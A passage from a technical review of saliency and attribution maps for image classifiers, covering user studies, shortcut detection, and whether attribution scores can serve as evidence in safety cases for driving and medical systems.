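| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for participants who hadn't been told about the shortcut. The medians can be read slightly more favorably, because SmoothGrad lowered the faulty network's rating by a point and left the normal network's at 4. It made people hesitate over the faulty network, but only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it.

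In other studies, people tried to predict what a classifier would do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), saliency maps helped participants significantly, but their predictions were still right only 60.7% of the time. They did worst on the classifier's errors, which matter most for safety, predicting 46.9% of the false positives and 36.7% of the false negatives, fewer than they would have by guessing. In an earlier test in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people judged which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were correct 52% of the time, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

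In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 people in three scenarios, including one with a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. How much a given attribution method helped varied widely between the scenarios. According to *Sparks of Explainability*, participants studied five examples with explanations and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images. A control group received maps computed from the image alone, without any information about the classifier. These plausible-looking maps made people worse at the task than having no explanation.

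A better automatic score doesn't seem to mean that a map helps people more. Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether maps help people classify ImageNet photographs and dog breeds. The maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images, and on dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone. The maps' automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier performed together. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) reports that the way a map is drawn changes how well people think it matches the object, an effect that an automatic alignment score doesn't capture.

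This weakens the practical case for many of the improvements attributed to adversarial training and pruning. A real gain in ROAD or the Gini index may not help anyone find a model's faults. User ratings don't show whether the maps help with this either, because the 65 students who preferred the robust networks' maps in Bhusal and colleagues' study were not asked to look for faults.

Software, rather than people, could examine the maps. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on 303,768 decisions by each of two chest X-ray networks, at the hospital that supplied the training data and two others, in the USA and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, and whether this helped to detect wrong decisions. Adding the measure to a detector based on the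 network's confidence never improved the area under the ROC curve by more than 0.011. For one of the networks, the relation between concentration and correctness reversed between hospitals, so adding the measure made the detector worse.

Chapagai and colleagues conclude that monitoring should rely mainly on confidence. Their experiment reduces each map to one number, and a radiologist might notice something in the map that is lost in the number. But it is the largest of these tests and covers the situation where a hospital would most want a warning.

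### Shortcuts that attributions uncovered

Attributions have nevertheless led researchers to real faults, including the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". *Seeing Why* (2026) reports another example, using exact evidence maps for quantum image classifiers. One classifier's evidence for leopards lay along the top edge of the image. A border two pixels wide, which covers 23% of the image, contained a median of 89% of the net evidence. The leopard photographs had a flaw at the top edge, where the first row of pixels was much darker than the row below it.

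The researchers then blanked out the border. Accuracy on leopards dropped to 10%, and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%. They had found and confirmed the pattern in the same test images, but it also appeared in the training images. They used the map to form the hypothesis that the classifier relied on the border, but the evidence for it came from changing the image.

Researchers are more likely to discover a model's faults when they look at many attribution maps together. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that a single map may not show a shortcut even if the model uses it consistently. Its method divides each image into meaningful segments, averages the attribution within each one and collects the results in a table. This exposed planted shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of the images. *Reproducibility study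 on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, which groups similar maps so that an unusual strategy forms its own cluster. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025), an automatic score found the planted shortcut in 79% of the affected datasets and raised no false alarms on the unaffected ones.

These successes don't contradict the failures in the user studies, because the maps served a different purpose. When a map highlights something suspicious, the reviewer can remove it and test the network again, so a false alarm leads to only one extra test. If nothing looks suspicious, the map suggests no such test, and the experiments with blurred backgrounds and untagged X-rays show that faulty networks can produce maps like this. Such a map is even weaker evidence that the network is sound if it comes from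 someone with an interest in the outcome, because people can deliberately alter a network's maps while hardly changing its predictions.

### Planted faults in robust and pruned networks

None of these planted-fault experiments compares standard, adversarially trained and pruned networks. The closest is Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST experiment, in which the standard networks' maps highlighted an irrelevant pattern and the robust networks' maps didn't. Neither kind of network relied on the pattern, so the result shows that adversarial training can reduce false alarms, but not whether it makes a map more likely to reveal an actual fault.

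The training procedure may also change the fault itself. In the earlier linear example with one strong and 400 weak features, suppose the strong feature is a hospital tag and the weak ones are faint signs of disease. The tag has the largest single attribution in the standard model's map but only a small share of the total. Without the tag, the model's margin falls from 2 to 1, so its prediction is still correct. After $\ell_\infty$ training with a budget of 0.1, the map shows only the tag. This makes the shortcut obvious, but the model no longer uses the signs of disease, so without the tag its margin is zero. Pruning the 400 smallest weights would have the same effect.

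A faint shortcut could have the opposite outcome. If its strength is below the budget, adversarial training removes it, and the cleaner map correctly reflects a sounder model. A comparison therefore has to measure each network's reliance on the planted signal separately, for example by adding the signal to images and counting how many predictions change. Reviewers who don't know about the signal could then judge faulty and sound networks produced by each training procedure, with the faulty ones matched for how strongly they rely on it. The useful results would be how many faulty networks the reviewers catch and how many sound ones they wrongly reject.

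## Attributions as evidence in a safety case

Before a sign classifier goes into a car, its developer has to convince others that the car will be safe enough with it. Developers in many industries do this with a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Safety standards for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require such cases, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

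A safety case starts with a claim, splits it into smaller claims and supports the smallest ones with evidence such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports each claim and lists the premises it depends on. A reviewer looks for premises that could be false even if the evidence is correct. An argument based on attribution maps has more of these premises than one based on a direct test.

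### The share of attribution inside the sign

The claim is: "The sign classifier decides from the sign, not the background." It would be a small part of a car's safety case, because a classifier that relies on the background could misread a familiar sign on an unfamiliar road. One possible piece of evidence is the share of the attribution map that falls inside the sign's outline:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{sign}} |\phi_i(x)|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i(x)|}$$

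An average share of 90% over 1,000 test images would support the claim only if the attribution maps are faithful to this classifier, the images represent the roads where the car will drive, and 90% is high enough.

The first premise is hard to establish, because removal tests depend on the network as well as the map, and some popular attribution methods can't generally show how the output would respond to a change. The second is a familiar problem in any test, but averaging makes it worse. If the share is 98% for 900 images and 18% for the other 100, the average is still 90%, even though the maps for a tenth of the images lie mostly on the background. The developer would have to report the lowest shares and the conditions in which they occur.

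The threshold needs its own justification. If the sign fills 64% of each photograph, an even map that contains no information about the classifier already has a share of 64%. Even with perfectly faithful maps, no fixed share separates safe classifiers from unsafe ones. For example, two classifiers could each have a margin (the score for "stop" minus the score for the closest other class) that is the sum of three contributions, each of which the map reports exactly.

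| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the sign's border | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| Contribution of the lettering | −4.8 | +1.0 |
| Contribution of the background | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Share inside the sign | 90% | 60% |
| Margin for "stop" | +0.4 | +5.0 |
| Margin if the background contributes nothing | −0.6 | +3.0 |

The first classifier has a much higher share than the second, but it recognises the stop sign only because of the background. The second would still answer "stop" on a neutral background, and on every background if none can contribute less than −2. The share is calculated from absolute values, so large contributions that cancel each other raise it without affecting the decision.

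### Swapping the background

A more direct test is to cut out each sign, place it on a different background and count how often the classifier's decision changes. This measures the behaviour that the claim describes, so the developer doesn't need a faithful attribution map or a threshold for attributions. The developer still has to decide how many changed decisions are acceptable, but safety engineers can connect that number to the car's behaviour and to accidents.

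Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen swap changes the decision. The probability of seeing no changes in $n$ independent trials is $(1 - p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit for $p$ at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no changed decisions in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of changed decisions is 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would produce no changes. A single changed decision in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 trials without a change.

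The formula assumes independent trials. A developer could produce 300 images by placing 10 signs on 30 backgrounds each, but if reliance on the background varies mainly from sign to sign, the test contains little more information than 10 trials, for which the limit is 26%. The result also applies only to the conditions tested. A test with backgrounds from German streets in daylight provides no limit for American highways at night.

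Cutting and pasting can itself affect the classifier's decision. To check for this, the tester can cut out the sign and paste it back onto its original background. If the decision still changes, the cut edges are a more likely cause than the new background. The test also doesn't measure accuracy. A classifier that outputs "stop" for every image would never change its decision, so the safety case needs separate evidence that the outputs are correct.

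Attribution maps can still help testers design this test. If many maps highlight the post below the sign, testers can add images of the sign with a different post or no post. A misleading map used this way leads to some extra testing, whereas one used as evidence in the safety case could hide a fault.

### What the AMLAS guidance accepts as evidence

The University of York's AMLAS guidance describes how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component, mainly for models that learn from labelled data, such as classifiers. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for its part of the safety argument.

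Under AMLAS, the safety requirements must always cover performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues call interpretability a "soft constraint". They recognise that it may be crucial to whether people accept a system, but a developer who makes it a safety requirement has to link it clearly to safety outcomes. Requiring the maps to be easy to read would not qualify by itself, but requiring a clinician who sees the map to detect at least 80% of the system's errors might, since undetected errors can harm patients.

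Developers must carry out at least one verification activity for every safety requirement. This can be testing or formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds. The template also permits other approaches if the developer supplies a separate argument and evidence for them. An attribution score could enter a safety case this way, but the developer would have to defend all the premises it depends on.

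Paterson and colleagues work through an illustrative case for a component that detects stop signs. They begin with the hazard that a car misses a sign and enters a junction at speed, and derive three requirements for the component:

- It detects a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of video frames within 80 metres.
- It reports a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

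They then translate these into a requirement for the model. Its mean average precision, a score that combines detection errors with errors in position, must be at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

To verify this, Paterson and colleagues propose test images that combine difficult conditions, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light, and a formal analysis of how much fog the model can tolerate. The evidence includes no attribution maps. They mention interpretability only among the wider design considerations, and add that developers should show that decisions made for such reasons don't compromise the safety requirements.

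The example and its numbers are hypothetical, but it shows how much work it takes to turn a hazard into a measurable requirement. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that defining precise metrics for safety requirements remains an open problem. An attribution score is even harder to relate to the hazard, because nobody has established how many accidents a given improvement in the Gini index or ROAD would prevent.

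AMLAS has also supported the development of ISO/PAS 8800, according to Paterson and colleagues. This specification covers AI safety in road vehicles, and the International Organization for Standardization published it in 2024.

### Explanations for users, investigators and certifiers

A user, an accident investigator and a certifier may use the same attribution map for different decisions, so evidence that it helps one of them doesn't automatically show that it helps the others.

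Users have to decide whether to accept each prediction. *What Clinicians Want* (2019), which includes a pilot study with 10 clinical stakeholders, defines explainability through attributes that help clinicians calibrate their trust in a model. Under this definition, an attribution map succeeds if clinicians rely on the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Bhusal and colleagues' students trusted the less accurate networks more, so their ratings would not support a safety claim, because higher trust alone does not meet this definition.

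Hawkins and colleagues suggest evaluating such properties with people. Their example is a system for diagnosing eye disease, which produces a segmentation map that divides the scan into regions. Testers could show clinicians this map without the diagnosis and check whether the clinicians can interpret it. That would be evidence about the map's usefulness to clinicians, but the accuracy of the diagnosis would still need separate tests.

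Showing users a map can also create a hazard. Paterson and colleagues describe an application of AMLAS to a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. After deployment, a new hazardous condition emerged in which the classification was correct but the tissue map marked too little tissue. A developer who gives users a map therefore has to analyse what happens when the prediction is right but the map is wrong.

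The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also separates information for users from evidence of performance. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. Article 15 sets separate requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of these articles prescribes attribution maps. A map might help a provider meet Article 13 or 14, but it wouldn't replace the accuracy and robustness evidence needed for Article 15.

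Investigators usually start with one event, such as a car failing to stop at a stop sign, and want to know what in the camera image led to the wrong decision. An attribution map can suggest a cause, such as a reflection on the sign, and the investigators can test this by removing the reflection from the image and running the classifier again. They need the recorded image and the exact version of the network the car used, since a retrained or pruned copy may give a different map.

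The European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes a similar distinction in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). Operational explainability serves the people who use a system, such as pilots. Development and post-operational explainability serves engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators.

Certifiers must answer the broadest question, which is how a system will behave in situations that haven't occurred yet. A few convincing attribution maps give them little evidence about this. They need results like those from the background-swap test, which come from a planned sample of conditions and include a failure rate with its uncertainty.

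### Do explanations support assurance?

The case for explanations starts from a weakness of testing. Engineers usually verify safety-critical software against a specification, but *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that many machine-learning systems have no clear specification written in advance. Their models learn from examples, and people can't tell what the models have learned by reading the weights.

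Explanations can partly fill this gap by letting experts compare what a model relies on with what they know. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient is ready to come off a ventilator, and an explanation shows that it relies heavily on the patient's bed number. The model could still score well on test data from the same hospital, where the sickest patients have certain beds. A clinician would recognise the bed number as a bad reason and ask for further tests. The paper concludes that explanations are valuable for assurance but not sufficient to establish safety. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) goes further and proposes a framework for building explainability into clinical safety work in Britain's National Health Service.

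Critics doubt that current explanations can serve as evidence of safety. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more trustworthy. They recommend rigorous validation inside and outside the hospital where developers built the model, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Dekker (2022), in *The Impact of Explainable Machine Learning on Innovation in Healthcare*, calls explainability a "harmful distraction" from patient safety and criticises policy proposals for leaving its meaning vague.

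*The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) questions the assumption, made in proposals that rely on explainability for safety, that clinicians have the technical and quantitative expertise to interrogate and debug a model. Without that expertise, the clinician in the ventilator example might recognise the bed number in a table of named features but miss a shortcut in a heatmap.

Despite the papers' titles, both sides agree that an explanation is not sufficient evidence of safety. They differ mainly over whether explanations add enough to justify requiring them. The planted-fault experiments support the critics when a clean map is used as reassurance, but they support the other side when a suspicious map leads to a new test. The ventilator example is easier than most image problems because every feature has a name and a clinical meaning, so experts have more knowledge to compare it with than they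 would for a single pixel.

A hospital can validate a model only on the patients and equipment it has, so it will miss a shortcut that works equally well at every test site. This is the best reason to look at attributions even when the test results are good. It justifies using them during development, but not accepting them in place of a test.

### Unstable maps as a warning signal

Some researchers want to use attribution measures directly as safety signals. Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana (2025), in *TriGuard*, combine a check of robustness with two measures of the attribution map. The first is entropy, which is low when the map concentrates on a few pixels. The second, the Attribution Drift Score, compares two Integrated Gradients maps $a^{(1)}$ and $a^{(2)}$ of the same image. One uses a black baseline and the other uses a blurred copy of the image:

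$$\mathrm{ADS} = \big\| a^{(1)} - a^{(2)} \big\|_2$$

Mahato and colleagues tested five architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their main finding is that networks can pass the robustness check and still have unstable attribution maps. For example, a DenseNet-121 trained on MNIST reached 99.18% accuracy and passed the check, but its drift was 3.53. They interpret this as a form of brittleness that accuracy and robustness tests miss.

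The drift score doesn't justify that interpretation. Changing the baseline changes the comparison that Integrated Gradients makes, so the two maps should usually differ. By completeness, their totals must differ if the network's outputs for the two baselines differ.

A linear model's attributions can change with the baseline even though its behaviour is very stable, since its gradient is the same at every input. With weights $w$ and baselines $x'$ and $x''$, the two attributions of feature $i$ are $w_i(x_i - x_i')$ and $w_i(x_i - x_i'')$, which differ by $w_i(x_i'' - x_i')$. For the weights $(2, -1)$ and the baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the drift, which is the Euclidean norm of these differences, is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. Halving the weights would halve the drift without changing any decision.

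The robustness check is also weaker than the term "formal verification" suggests. It searches for a successful attack with projected gradient descent and adds a simplified check of the limits of the allowed range. Failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists. Mahato and colleagues also ran CROWN-IBP, which calculates guaranteed bounds on the network's output. In the main results, 11 of 15 networks passed the first check, but only one passed CROWN-IBP. Mahato and colleagues attribute the failures to features of the larger architectures that make the bounds hard to calculate, so failing CROWN-IBP doesn't prove that a network is fragile.

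The table's figures for error under attack may be mislabelled. A ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 57.40% on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, but the table gives its error under attack as 0.00%. An attack can't reduce the error on the same images from 42.6% to zero. The paper's description of the experiment lists accuracy under attack instead, which would make more sense. If the figures are accuracies, this network misclassified every image under attack, even though it passed the robustness check.

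Mahato and colleagues found no correlation between drift and the figures in this column ($r = 0.00$), and concluded that drift provides complementary information. But a measure unrelated to safety would also show zero correlation. To show that drift is a useful warning, they would need to find that networks with high drift fail more often on some other test, such as one using images from a new camera.

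They also tried to reduce drift by penalizing the entropy of the input gradient during training. In one table, drift for a small network on MNIST falls from 16.64 without the penalty to 1.73 with the strongest one, while accuracy falls only from 98.51% to 97.92%. Another table gives the drift without the penalty as 2.93, which would make the improvement much smaller. Drift fell with the penalty in six of the 12 combinations of architecture and dataset that the paper reports both with and without it, and rose in the other six.

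For a better warning signal, the tester could keep the attribution method and baseline fixed and vary a condition the car will encounter, such as by comparing maps of the same sign in light and heavy rain. A large change in the maps would still not prove a fault, because the network may correctly rely on different parts of the sign when rain hides some of them. The tester would then cover the parts highlighted in the maps and check whether the decision changes.

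### What this means for choosing a training procedure

A developer who chooses a training procedure because its attribution maps score better may improve the evidence in the safety case without making the car safer. Suppose retraining the first classifier in the earlier table changes the contributions of the border and the lettering to +9.2 and −9.8. The share of attribution inside the sign rises from 90% to 95%, but the two contributions still add up to −0.6. The classifier therefore depends on the background exactly as much as before, and the background-swap test would give the same result for both versions.

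If a developer trains 11 networks and keeps the one with the best attribution score, part of that network's lead may be luck. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to hide the final verification data from the development team, so that the team can't tailor the model to it. Similarly, a score used to choose the network shouldn't count as independent evidence in the safety case. Scoring the network again on new images would remove some of the luck, but not a confound in the network itself. Hsia and colleagues' detector raised faithfulness scores without materially changing the classifier's ordinary predictions, and it would raise them on new texts too.

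Suwal and colleagues describe pruning as particularly valuable in safety-critical settings, where regulatory compliance and trust call for explanations that people can understand. A safety case, however, would begin with the classifier's performance. If, for example, the car needed a classifier with at least 97% accuracy on the LISA signs, the standard VGG-16 and the one trained with the smaller adversarial budget would qualify. All nine pruned versions and the one trained with the larger adversarial budget would fail, however good their attribution maps were. If analysis showed that 90% was enough, all of these networks would remain candidates, and the developer could reasonably consider their maps along with speed and cost.

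Average accuracy is not enough for the final choice, because some errors are more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that mistaking a 40 mph sign for 30 mph matters less than mistaking it for 70 mph. Pruning can also reduce accuracy more on some classes than on others. The developer would therefore need separate results for each sign and each dangerous type of error.

The argument for including adversarial training in a safety case is stronger, because robustness is one of the two mandatory types of requirement in AMLAS. The developer still has to show that the perturbation budget corresponds to real conditions on the road. Hawkins and colleagues note that knowing a network tolerates pixel changes of less than 0.06 reveals little about how it performs in rain. An adversarially trained classifier should therefore undergo the same rain, fog and glare tests as a standard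 one. If it passes more of them, that is a safety reason to prefer it, whatever its attribution maps look like.

Whichever procedure the developer chooses, the evidence has to come from the network that will run in the car. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the car's hardware needs a version of the model with less precise weights, so they repeat the verification on that hardware. A network that is pruned after testing also has to be verified again. The original network passed 300 background swaps, but that result gives no upper bound on the pruned network's failure rate, even if the two networks' attribution maps look alike.
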